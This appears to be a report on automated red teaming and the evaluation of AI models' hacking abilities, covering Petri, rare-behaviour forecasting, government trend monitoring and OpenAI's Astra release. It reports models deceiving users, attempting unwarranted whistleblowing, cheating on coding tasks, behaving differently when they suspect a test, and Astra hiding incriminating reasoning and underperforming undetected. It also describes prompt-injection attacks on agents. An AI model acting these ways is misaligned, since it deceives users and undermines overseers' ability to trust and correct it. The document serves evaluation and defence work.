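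The results can guide the next round towards higher scores or towards scenarios unlike any the prober has tried. A search that aims only for high scores tends to find one weakness and exploit it repeatedly, as the first large experiment showed.

### Half a million questions for a chatbot

In 2022 testers still relied mainly on people to write probes. That year Anthropic released 38,961 such attacks with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used a model instead. Most of them worked at DeepMind, and their target was a chatbot built on the company's Gopher model. They used Gopher to write the questions as well, and a smaller model to judge whether the chatbot's replies were offensive. They compared four ways of generating questions:

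- asking Gopher to continue a list of questions to ask someone, with no examples
- adding questions to the prompt that had already drawn offensive replies
- training Gopher further on the successful questions
- reinforcement learning, which rewarded Gopher whenever a question drew an offensive reply

The plain list produced 500,000 questions, and the judge marked 3.7% of the replies, or 18,444, as offensive. With reinforcement learning, the rate rose above 40%. But 78% of those questions contained the word "invisible", because asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible usually worked and training reinforced it. A developer learns less from many successes with one trick than from fewer successes spread over many topics. When the researchers penalised Gopher more heavily for drifting from its original style, its questions were about as varied and effective as those of paid human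 adversaries.

The search also exposed faults that people had missed. Perez and colleagues listed the 100 phrases most likely to make a reply offensive, and 37 of them never appeared in an earlier collection of human attacks on chatbots. Of the same half-million replies, 1,709 repeated at least 13 consecutive words from the training data, and in 821 of those the copied passage appeared only once in that data. Another 100,000 questions asking for phone numbers drew 3,206 replies that contained a phone number, and some of the numbers belonged to real people.

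OpenAI later tried to make the attacks less repetitive. It used one model to generate many different goals for an attacker, then trained another to pursue each of them, rewarding it for attacks that were varied as well as successful.

### When the judge is wrong

A search can also go wrong by exploiting the judge's mistakes. In an example from *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), a chatbot replied to a question about friendship with a cat by politely explaining that cats cannot be friends with humans. The judge gave this reply a 98.71% probability of being toxic. A prober rewarded for high scores will learn to elicit more replies like it. The paper also reports that none of its human participants elicited a reply that scored above 50%, and it treats this as evidence for the strength of automated search. However, some of the automated search's advantage may have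 come from scoring errors like the one about the cat.

Even a good judge produces mostly false alarms when the behaviour is rare. Suppose the target misbehaves in ten of 10,000 probes. A judge that catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would flag nine real cases and about 100 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its flags would be correct.

Reading 109 transcripts takes a few days, so the search still saves a great deal of time. But the number of flags is nearly useless for measuring how often the target misbehaves. The flags would put the rate at about 1.1%, eleven times the true one, and a target that never misbehaved would still get about 100 flags. The tester could subtract the expected false alarms, but only if she knew their rate very precisely. If the judge wrongly flagged 1.1% of harmless transcripts instead of 1%, false alarms alone would account for all 109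 flags.

A second judge with the same error rates would confirm about eight of the nine real cases and only one of the 100 false alarms, if its mistakes were independent of the first judge's. But two language models are likely to misread some of the same transcripts, so the improvement would be smaller. People therefore have to check the flags, as they do when they review transcripts for cheating.

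### Searching for unknown abilities

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) used the loop to look for abilities as well as faults. The prober sees a random selection of earlier tasks and writes a new one as a short program, with instructions and a scoring rule. It checks how easily the target solves a draft and adjusts the difficulty. The system discards tasks that are too similar to earlier ones, has the target try the rest several times, and records which ones the target consistently solves or fails.

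With OpenAI's GPT-4o as both prober and target, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 distinct tasks in 25 groups, at about $0.10 per task. GPT-4o solved a logic riddle with 17 clues, but when told to reverse a sentence, capitalise each word and replace "dog" with "cat", it failed to make the replacement. After 5,000 rounds, about a fifth of new proposals were still unlike any earlier ones, so the search was far from covering everything GPT-4o could do.

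The results depended heavily on the prober. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote the tasks for the same target, it produced 2,873 tasks in 46 groups, many of them stranger, such as tasks on quantum-inspired biology. Because of this variation, Lu and colleagues recommend using several probers, and the list from any one of them is not a full inventory of the target's abilities.

People who reviewed a sample found 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. They also checked the automated scoring, and its F1 score was 0.86. F1 combines precision, the share of answers the judge accepted that were really correct, with recall, the share of correct answers that it accepted:

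F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

The judge was slightly too generous, and it agreed with people least on very difficult tasks, which matter most near a capability threshold. Hacking tests that require the model to find a flag do not need such a judge.

A judge's F1 score also depends on how often the behaviour it looks for occurs. The judge in the example above, with 8% precision and 90% recall, has an F1 of 0.15, but it would have scored 0.94 if half of the transcripts had shown misbehaviour. The 0.86 that Lu and colleagues measured therefore does not show how well such a judge would find a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand conversations.

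### Petri and its successors

Lu and colleagues tested single exchanges of text. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a free tool of the same name that tests longer conversations. The target can also use simulated software. A researcher writes a "seed", a short description of a scenario and the behaviour to look for. In one seed, the target reviews a patient's case on a hospital system and could switch off the monitoring of its recommendations. The prober, which Anthropic calls the auditor, plays the user, invents the output of every tool, and can rewind the conversation to try a different approach. The judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 characteristics, such as deceiving the user.

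Anthropic tried 111 seeds on 14 models. Five models each served as both auditor and judge, so each target produced 555 transcripts and received 2,775 scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 were roughly tied as the safest, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at rates that Anthropic called concerning. Anthropic built the tool, wrote the seeds and made Claude Sonnet 4.5, though it used judges from three companies to limit bias. It advises readers to compare scores between models rather than treat them as absolute rates, because they depend on the choice of seeds.

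The judges were only moderately consistent. When the same model scored a transcript twice in preliminary tests, the correlation between the two scores was usually between 0.75 and 0.85. GPT-5 scored OpenAI's models more leniently than the other judges did. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was the auditor, it mistook itself for the target in about 10% of transcripts.

Some of the behaviour may have been a response to an obviously invented story. Models sometimes tried to report a company to outsiders for dumping clean water into the ocean, even though this was harmless according to the documents, perhaps because they thought the story called for a whistleblower. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it would with real users, and the auditors gave it plenty of clues, such as using the word "curious" 233 times as often as people do in real chats.

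Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds and a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages before the target sees them. The filter and rewritten versions of the old seeds together produced a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models mentioned being tested. Anthropic had no firm evidence on how often models noticed a test without mentioning it. The new, more realistic scenarios also buried the opportunity to misbehave among routine material, and some models apparently overlooked it. A low score for misbehaviour can therefore mean that the model declined the opportunity or never noticed it.

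A more direct way to make a test realistic is to use real material. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) gave the auditor actual instructions, tool descriptions and code from coding assistants. The average score on the paper's measure of how well a test passes for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate at which models cheated on the coding tasks did not change significantly, which is mildly reassuring about earlier results from less realistic tests.

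Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit organisation, and released an add-on called Dish that runs the target with its real instructions and scaffold. Anthropic also connected Petri to Bloom, a tool that examines one chosen behaviour in depth. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the organisation now develops Petri with AISI's red team.

In January 2026 Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits can catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly. A model that behaved well whenever its inputs looked like a test would be much harder to catch.

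### From a thousand probes to a million conversations

A developer may test a model with a few thousand prompts, then release it to users who send it millions. If each prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of drawing a dangerous reply, a million prompts have a 63% chance of drawing at least one, but a test of 1,000 would almost certainly find none.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures before they occur. A single harmless reply reveals little, but the same request may draw a harmful one if the tester sends it often enough. The researchers call the fraction of replies that show the behaviour the request's elicitation probability, p. They convert it to a score,

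ψ = −log(−log p),

take the ten highest scores in the test, and fit a straight line to them against the logarithm of n, where the request in question is among the riskiest one in n. Extending the line gives the elicitation probability to expect from the riskiest request in a much larger number. The straight line rests on a result from the statistics of extreme values, which describes how the largest values in many kinds of data grow with the size of the sample.

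The line means that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one in 10,000. In base 10, −log p has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. Falling by another third brings it to 2.67, so the riskiest request in 10,000 should succeed about 0.2% of the time. The forecast for the riskiest in 100,000 is 1.7%. A tester with only 1,000 requests, none of which had ever worked, could therefore foresee that somebody would eventually find one that works about once in 60 tries.

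Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 requests per substance, made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000, and compared these with what happened in sets of up to 90,000. The forecast for the riskiest request was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on a bell curve. But the method's average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold, so some of the misses must have been very large.

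The forecast assumes that users will send the same kinds of requests as the tester did. It fails if users find new uses for the model, or if attackers study its refusals and adapt. It can also fail if the test set is too small to include any truly risky requests. Because the line depends on only ten points, a few unusual points can change its slope. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in requests, so a forecast for billions of requests is untested.

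Cost is a further obstacle for long hacking tasks. The researchers mostly avoided repeated sampling by directly calculating the probability of one specific harmful sentence. A network intrusion can't be reduced to one sentence, so a tester would have to run every scenario many times. AISI paid about $10 for a long attempt at a single challenge. At that price, running 1,000 scenarios 100 times each would cost about $1 million.

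### Automated attacks on Astra's refusals

Developers use much the same loop to test safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) introduced a model trained to attack other OpenAI models, partly because the latest ones had saturated the usual tests. GPT-Red sends a prompt and uses the response to adjust its next attempt, dropping attacks that fail and developing those that work, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026). OpenAI also used automated red teaming to strengthen the classifiers that monitor GPT-5.6 for hacking misuse.

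OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two automated tests of whether the model refuses harmful requests. Both ran without the classifiers and other protections that surround the released product. One used a fixed set of prompts on biology, violence and hacking, written by attacker models such as GPT-Red. Half of the prompts came from an attacker whose prompts OpenAI had not used in training Astra, so the model could not have learned to refuse those attacks. OpenAI reports high refusal rates for Astra and lower rates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

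The comparison with Sol overstates Astra's relative robustness, because the attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. Suppose two models are equally robust, and each fails on a different 5% of prompts. If a test set contained only prompts that had defeated the older model, the older model would refuse none of them and the newer one would refuse nearly all. OpenAI acknowledges that it expected low scores from the older models for this reason.

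In the other test, the attackers could respond to Astra's answers over several turns. Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of n attacks. This is a demanding standard, because a model that gives in to 1% of independent attacks has only a 37% chance of passing a test of a hundred. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test. The attackers were quite different from those used in its training, so the result is stronger evidence of general robustness, though human attackers may still think of approaches that no model has tried.

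OpenAI tested separately for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document to redirect an agent that reads it. Astra resisted 99.79% of these automated attacks, up from 96.23%, so the share that succeeded fell to about one eighteenth of what it had been.

OpenAI also looked for unwanted behaviour that no attacker had provoked. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may have behaved better, but its misbehaviour may also have been harder to detect. The system card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests without being detected.

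### Looking for hacking behaviour

Automated search needs few enough conversations that it can be repeated on successive checkpoints. Petri 2.0 used only 362 per model. But the search stays close to scenarios people have already imagined. Anthropic found that current models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios and better at varying ones that people had written. Petri might have given warning of the Hugging Face break-in, but probably only if somebody had written a seed instruction about cheating.

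If half a million probes find nothing, the tester can be 95% confident that the target misbehaves in fewer than about one in 170,000 probes of the same kind, assuming the judge misses nothing. That is an impressive result for short questions to a chatbot, but it provides almost no evidence about an attack that takes 15 hours.

Long attacks are hard to simulate with a tool like Petri because the auditor makes up what the target sees. When the target lists the services on an imaginary machine, the auditor has to invent them and stay consistent over hundreds of later commands. If the target writes an exploit, the auditor can only guess whether it would work. Anthropic warns that the auditor may not be able to simulate complex technical environments. A real cyber range solves this problem, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, and at that price 10,000 probes would cost nearly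 $1.7 million.

Testers can use the automated search to decide what to test in a cyber range, which takes more effort. For example, if the coding assistant logs in to the imaginary payroll server during the search, testers can hide a working password in the range, give the assistant an unrelated job, and see whether it takes the password and how far it gets.

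## Government monitoring of the trend across models

A developer can compare its newest model with its own earlier ones but seldom gets to test a competitor's model before release. Competitors' published scores come from different challenges, scaffolds and token budgets, so they are a poor measure of how fast hacking ability is growing across the industry. A government institute can give many developers' models the same tests year after year and use the trend to estimate how long defenders have before models reach a dangerous level.

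### What governments add

AISI had studied more than 30 advanced systems by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. CAISI tracks Chinese models in the same way. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025, was the most capable Chinese model at the time but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. CAISI could make that comparison because it had already tested the DeepSeek model.

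Governments also employ security specialists, some of whom have access to secret intelligence about real attackers. The NCSC, which helped review the design of Zero Energy, belongs to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Outsiders can't judge how much secret knowledge improves a test, but OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) shows what the specialists can do. In July 2025 CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. It found two that might let an attacker control that computer remotely and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought that OpenAI's protections made the flaws useless to attackers. It then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the AI agent itself, and the attack worked about half the time. CAISI was testing the product's defences rather than the model's hacking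 ability, but its first conclusion was wrong in much the same way that a low score on a hacking test can be.

A government can also pass a warning on to the people who have to act on it. Developers issue warnings too, but a sceptical business may take these for advertising because developers are describing their own products. After AISI tested Mythos Preview, the UK government wrote an open letter advising business leaders to plan for a rapid increase in models' abilities over the next year. According to The Record, the letter cited AISI's finding that Mythos was "more capable at cyber offence than any model we have previously assessed". The security technologist Bruce Schneier was among the researchers who cautioned that early claims about Mythos might overstate the immediate threat, because similar warnings had accompanied earlier AI tools.

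AISI and the NCSC also advise defenders on using AI. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces their joint work on how AI can help organisations harden their systems and detect attacks.

### How governments get the models

Most government access to models before release depends on the developers' consent. Britain's AISI had begun testing models before release by February 2024, and in April it agreed with its American counterpart to test models jointly and share access to them. AISI published the results of their joint tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 in December.

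The cooperation continued after the American institute became CAISI in 2025. That September, OpenAI described its agreements with both institutes as voluntary and wrote that CAISI had been evaluating its models for more than a year, including for hacking ability. AISI made a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began working with Microsoft on tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards in May 2026. Two months later, according to NIST, AISI and CAISI compared a Chinese model with leading American ones whose safeguards had been switched off, which an ordinary customer could not have done.

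A developer that cooperates voluntarily can also decide when to hand over the model. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November 2026, Diario TI reports, and OpenAI released the model in the middle of the month. AISI had time to run Zero Energy twelve times, but OpenAI had a few days at most to act on the result before launch. The public learned of the result on 1 December, about two weeks after the release.

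In the US, outsiders also don't fully know the government's standards. In August 2026, the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced models but decided not to publish it, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (2026).

The European Union relies on a law, the AI Act. Since August 2025, it has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most powerful ones, to evaluate their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, require access to a model, including its source code, and evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's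 worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can therefore compel developers to give it access, while AISI has to request it. But the Act does not require a government test before each launch, so the Commission's powers are better suited to investigating a model that has already raised concern than to giving early warning. AISI's voluntary arrangements can provide earlier access, as long as developers keep cooperating.

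### Fitting a time horizon

To compare models over several years, AISI needs a measure that doesn't stop at 100%. It uses the time horizon, following a method developed by METR. Each task has a human time t, the time a skilled person needs to complete it. For each model, the tester looks at how the success rate falls as t rises, and fits the curve

P(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ).

Here P is the chance of success, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k determines how steeply success falls on longer tasks. P follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of the human time, t. The odds of success, P ÷ (1 − P), equal (h ÷ t)ᵏ, so their logarithm falls in a straight line as the logarithm of t rises. On this scale, going from one hour to two is as big a step as from eight hours to sixteen.

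Suppose that h is 8 hours and k is 1. Each doubling of the task length then halves the odds:

| Human time | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 2 hours | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 4 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |

This model has an 80% time horizon of 2 hours. In general, an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is h ÷ 4^(1/k). With h still at 8 hours, the 80% horizon would be 4 hours if k were 2 and 30 minutes if k were 0.5. The tester therefore has to know how steeply success falls as well as where it reaches 50%.

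Such an estimate applies only to tasks and conditions similar to those tested. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resembled those in AISI's CTF suite and the model could use up to 2.5 million tokens on each.

The fit becomes unreliable when a model stops failing, as Mythos Preview did on AISI's longest tasks. An h of 50 hours could fit such results about as well as an h of 500 hours. In its July 2026 study of token budgets, AISI used a penalised fit, which penalises extreme values to keep the estimate from growing towards infinity. This makes a calculation possible but doesn't provide the missing information about longer tasks.

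Once every model has a horizon, the tester takes the models that were the best of their time and plots the base-2 logarithm of their horizons against their release dates. The tester then fits a straight line to the points. The slope is the number of doublings per month, and the doubling time is one divided by the slope.

### From eight months to less than five

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, at both the 50% and 80% success rates. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* called this an upper bound, so the real doubling time could be shorter. In February 2026 AISI lowered its estimate to 4.7 months, counting from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. At that rate the horizon would grow 5.9-fold in a year, compared with 2.8-fold under the earlier estimate.

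The estimate could have fallen this much even if progress did not speed up between November and February. The November figure came from a trend that went back to early 2023, while the February figure left out the slower progress before late 2024, so part of the fall may be due to the choice of starting date.

By May, two new models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had far exceeded both trends. AISI could not say whether they marked the start of a faster trend or a single jump. Both models were close to the limit of what the suite could measure, so their distance from the old trend line was very uncertain.

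AISI fitted the line to only a few models, so it checked how much the result depended on any one of them by removing each in turn and refitting the line. The doubling time before Mythos stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model changed it much. The check cannot detect problems that affect every model, such as an error in the task times.

Many of the task times are experts' estimates. If every estimate were twice the true time, every horizon would also be twice too long, but the doubling time would be the same. If experts overestimated only the long tasks, models would seem to improve faster than they really did, because newer models' higher horizons depend on those tasks. AISI can't easily rule this out because it has few human timings for its six longest tasks. Experts could also have underestimated the long tasks, in which case the horizon has been growing faster than AISI thought.

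AISI used METR's software tasks to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. This is similar to the result from AISI's own tasks, which makes it less likely that the fast growth is peculiar to those tasks. The check is only partial, because both organisations use the same kind of curve and many of the same models, so a fault in the method could affect both results.

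AISI presents the exponential curve as an imperfect model of past results rather than a forecast, and says the evidence does not show when models will reach any particular threshold.

### How much warning the trend gives

Governments still have to plan, and extending the line gives them a rough estimate of the time they have. If the doubling time stays the same, then

lead time = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present horizon).

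The logarithm is the number of doublings left before the horizon reaches the threshold. In July 2026, the best models had an 80% horizon of about 2 hours with AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. If the threshold were 16 hours, a figure chosen only for illustration, the horizon would have to double three times to reach it. At 4.7 months per doubling, that gives about 14 months of warning.

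With 50 million tokens, the best models had a horizon of roughly 14 hours, and the trend was about 60% steeper. That shortens the doubling time from 4.7 months to about 2.9 months (4.7 ÷ 1.6). Growing from 14 to 16 hours takes 0.19 doublings (log₂(16 ÷ 14)), so the warning is 0.57 months, or about 17 days.

The token budget changes both the present horizon and the slope of the trend. Calculating all four combinations shows how much each contributes:

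| Present 80% horizon | Doubling every 4.7 months | Doubling every 2.9 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 14 months | 9 months |
| 14 hours | 4 weeks | 2.5 weeks |

The longer starting horizon accounts for most of the lost preparation time. A minister who heard only the first number would think she had more than a year to prepare, even though an attacker willing to pay for more tokens might have a model past the threshold within the month.

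The 17-day figure is less precise than it looks because the 14-hour horizon is itself an extrapolation. If the true horizon were 7 hours, the lead time would be three and a half months, and if it were 28 hours, the best models would already be past the threshold. The doubling time of 2.9 months is also rough. AISI found the trend 60% steeper for models released over the previous year, while its 4.7-month estimate goes back to late 2024.

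Measuring the horizon at an 80% success rate delays the warning even further when attackers can retry. The model in the example above, with an 80% horizon of 2 hours, would already solve a third of 16-hour tasks. With three independent attempts at such a task, it would have a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. A government worried about attackers who can retry should use a 50% success rate or lower.

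A threshold of "16 hours" is therefore unclear unless the government also states the success rate and the token budget. The government can then use the doubling time to decide when to start preparing. If its agencies need six months and the horizon doubles every 2.9 months, they should start when the horizon reaches about 4 hours, because it will double roughly twice in that time. If it doubles every 4.7 months, they could wait until it reaches about 6.6 hours. Because the doubling time is uncertain, starting at 4 hours is the better choice, since preparing a few months too early does much less harm than learning too late that models have passed the threshold.

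### The lag of open-weight models

The lead time calculated above applies to the best models, which are mostly closed. For many defenders, the date when an open-weight model reaches the same level is more important. To estimate the delay, AISI matches each leading open model with a closed one that performed about as well and counts the months between their release dates.

In July 2026, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for open models, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. Both ends of the July range come from GLM-5.2, one from CTF tasks and the other from simulated networks. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about five months behind on CTF tasks but did much worse on The Last Ones, where it fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability even when it was new. For longer attacks,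 the range of four to seven months therefore describes the best open model rather than open models in general.

The lag between open and closed models appears to have narrowed since 2025, which is plausible, but the July figures come from only two open models. The method is also coarse, because the measured lag depends on when companies released the closed models used for comparison. If no closed model of similar strength came out in a given month, the tester has to match the open model with an earlier or later one. AISI also did little to adapt its tests to the open models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly, so the real lag may be shorter.

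A lag of a few months can leave a large gap in ability. If the best closed models double their horizon every 4.7 months, an open model four months behind has about 55% of their horizon, and one seven months behind has about 36%. If the doubling time falls to 2.9 months, the same lags leave the open model with about 39% and 19%. The gap in ability is then larger, but defenders have no more time than before, because open models still catch up four to seven months later.

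### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July. They described the results as preliminary and could run only a selection of tests because of how the model was hosted.

One was ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University based on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. The model receives a known flaw and tries to develop it into a working attack. It earns credit for each stage, from reaching the faulty code and making it crash to the most serious outcome, running any code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open model. But Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, while the best models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41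 flaws. If the 41 flaws were a random sample of similar flaws, the one-sided 95% upper bound on Kimi K3's success rate at the final stage would be 7%.

The agencies also tested the models on The Last Ones, a range with a 32-step attack, allowing 100 million tokens per attempt. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, GLM-5.2 completed 11, and the best American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. This shows that it can do so, but ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely: the exact 95% confidence interval is from less than 1% to 45%.

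Mythos Preview became the first closed model to complete The Last Ones in April, and Kimi K3 became the first open model to do so about three months later. A monitor who measured the lag by first completion would put it at about three months, but Kimi K3 was still well behind the best closed models on average steps and on ExploitBench. First completion may matter more to defenders of small, poorly protected networks, since a criminal can run the model many times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks in these tests.

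CAISI also combines results from different tests into a single scale of hacking ability, on which a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. A model with a 50% chance of solving a task would have about a 91% chance after gaining 400 points. The scale allows one trend line to cover models that took different tests, but Kimi K3's position on it came from ExploitBench alone. A model that was unusually weak at writing exploits but strong at everything else would therefore look weaker overall than it was. Because of this, the assessment gave Kimi K3 a wider margin of error than the other models.

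Moonshot later published the parameters under its own licence, according to TechInformed. After that, the two governments could not withdraw the model, so their assessment was useful mainly as a warning.

### What the NCSC expects in 2027

The NCSC applied the same reasoning to the models that solved Zero Energy. In the agency's post of 1 December 2026, Peter Haigh estimated the open-weight lag at four to six months, slightly shorter than AISI's July range, and concluded that open models would probably match Astra's hacking ability during 2027, Help Net Security reports.

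GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so a lag of four to seven months would put an open equivalent between January and April 2027. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November, the range would be mid-March to mid-June. Even a ten-month lag, the longest AISI measured in 2025, would put both open equivalents before the end of September 2027, so Haigh's estimate leaves some room for a longer lag.

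The forecast's weakest point is its assumption that open models will follow the latest jumps as quickly as they followed earlier progress. AISI measured the lag by matching open models with closed ones released up to February 2026, and it warned that the result did not predict whether open models would repeat the larger gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Developers of open models may need more time or computing power to match those gains. Businesses that prepare for 2027 will still lose little if the models arrive in 2028, since most of the NCSC's advice also protects them from human attackers. According to Diario TI, Haigh said that defenders could detect such attacks, but that this would help only if they reacted in time.

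### The forecast that failed

AISI expected that no public model would solve its Zero Energy range in 2026, but GPT-6 Astra, released in September, solved it in every completed run. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian, according to Engadget.

The router error partly excuses AISI's forecast, which was about the network it had designed, and models might have taken longer to defeat that network. But the Astra models succeeded more reliably than Mythos Preview did when it first completed The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts.

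AISI kept raising its forecasts during 2026, but progress was still faster than it predicted, according to CursDeGuvernare. This pattern is more worrying than a single wrong forecast, which would not prove much about AISI's judgement because an event with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. A forecaster whose errors are random should overestimate progress about as often as she underestimates it. If she always has to correct in the same direction, she is probably adjusting too little.

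The time-horizon trend could not have corrected this forecast directly. AISI calculates time horizons from its CTF suite and excludes the ranges because it had too few of them to fit a curve. Zero Energy also required the agents to find a route that nobody had planted, and the suite contains no problems of that kind. Even someone who extended the trend line perfectly would have had to guess how many hours of skilled work this problem required.

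The trend could, however, have helped AISI decide how hard to make the range. At the doubling times used above, the horizon of the best models roughly doubles or triples in the five months AISI needed to build Zero Energy. A range designed to defeat the models available at the start would therefore be used to test much stronger ones. Its designers have to plan for the models expected at the end of the range's intended use. For a range meant to last another year after completion, that would mean a horizon about 12 times the starting one on the slower trend and about 55 times on the faster one.

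A difference that large makes it risky to rely on a single date. AISI could publish a probability for each of several dates, state the token budget and starting access it assumes, and check these forecasts against every new model. Readers could then see whether the forecasts were improving. The Jakarta Post reports that, after the Astra results, AISI wrote that there was no evidence the acceleration would slow. That is a reason to plan for continued fast progress, although the period of acceleration AISI describes, from April to December 2026, is short and includes only a handful of leading models.

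## From test results to a release decision

OpenAI published enough about GPT-6 Astra for outsiders to follow the model from the first worrying result to its release. The company acted before it was sure what the model could do, and released it after concluding that Astra had reached the highest level in OpenAI's framework.

### From a precaution to a Critical rating

In February 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and for the first time treated a model as High for hacking. This was a precaution, according to the company's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), so it did not require proof that the model had reached that level. The rating required stronger safeguards. OpenAI combines refusals trained into the model, classifiers that look for misuse, and later checks to find and stop abusive users. It says it has strengthened these safeguards with each launch since February.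 For GPT-5.6 it added classifiers that read the model's internal activity.

In the space of a few days, internal tests of Astra indicated large gains in programming and hacking. OpenAI also consulted experts, and concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It announced this the next day without publishing any scores. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security rules, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and better protection for the model's parameters. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training, so that staff could interrupt risky actions. These measures addressed theft of the model and unauthorised actions by it, both of which can do harm before release.

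OpenAI also paused training for a reason other than Astra's test scores. After the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra, it stopped some of its training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, to make its training systems more secure. It held back larger training runs for later versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the big run it had paused on 28 August.

On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra had reached Critical. Its evidence included a perfect score on ExploitBench, the public test on flaws in Chrome's V8 component. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5%, according to the Michael Dukakis Institute, a think tank. Because Astra might have seen solutions to the public test, OpenAI built another set from 20 serious V8 flaws made public between June and August 2026. On this set, Astra ran its own code on the target much more often than Sol did and used far fewer tokens. It also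 found and used two previously unknown flaws.

OpenAI's experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra built an attack that began when the browser opened a web file, escaped the sandbox that separates web content from the rest of the computer, and ran commands on the machine. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

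This is strong evidence of ability, but it does not quite match the wording of the Critical threshold. The condition on zero-day exploits requires success against many hardened critical systems without human intervention. OpenAI described one browser and one operating system, and did not explain how much its experts had steered the model. The evidence supports treating Astra as Critical more than it shows that Astra met the condition.

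### What customers received

OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later, despite its Critical rating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. OpenAI's framework allowed the company to release a model with that rating once it judged that its safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm.

Ordinary customers could use Astra for defensive work such as reviewing code for security flaws, but it would not write exploits for them, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI planned to extend access later through Daybreak Blue, part of its programme for vetted defenders. It made Astra refuse a wider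 range of requests from accounts it considered risky. Monitors could also stop a task if the model seemed to be exceeding its permissions. OpenAI warned that these measures would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

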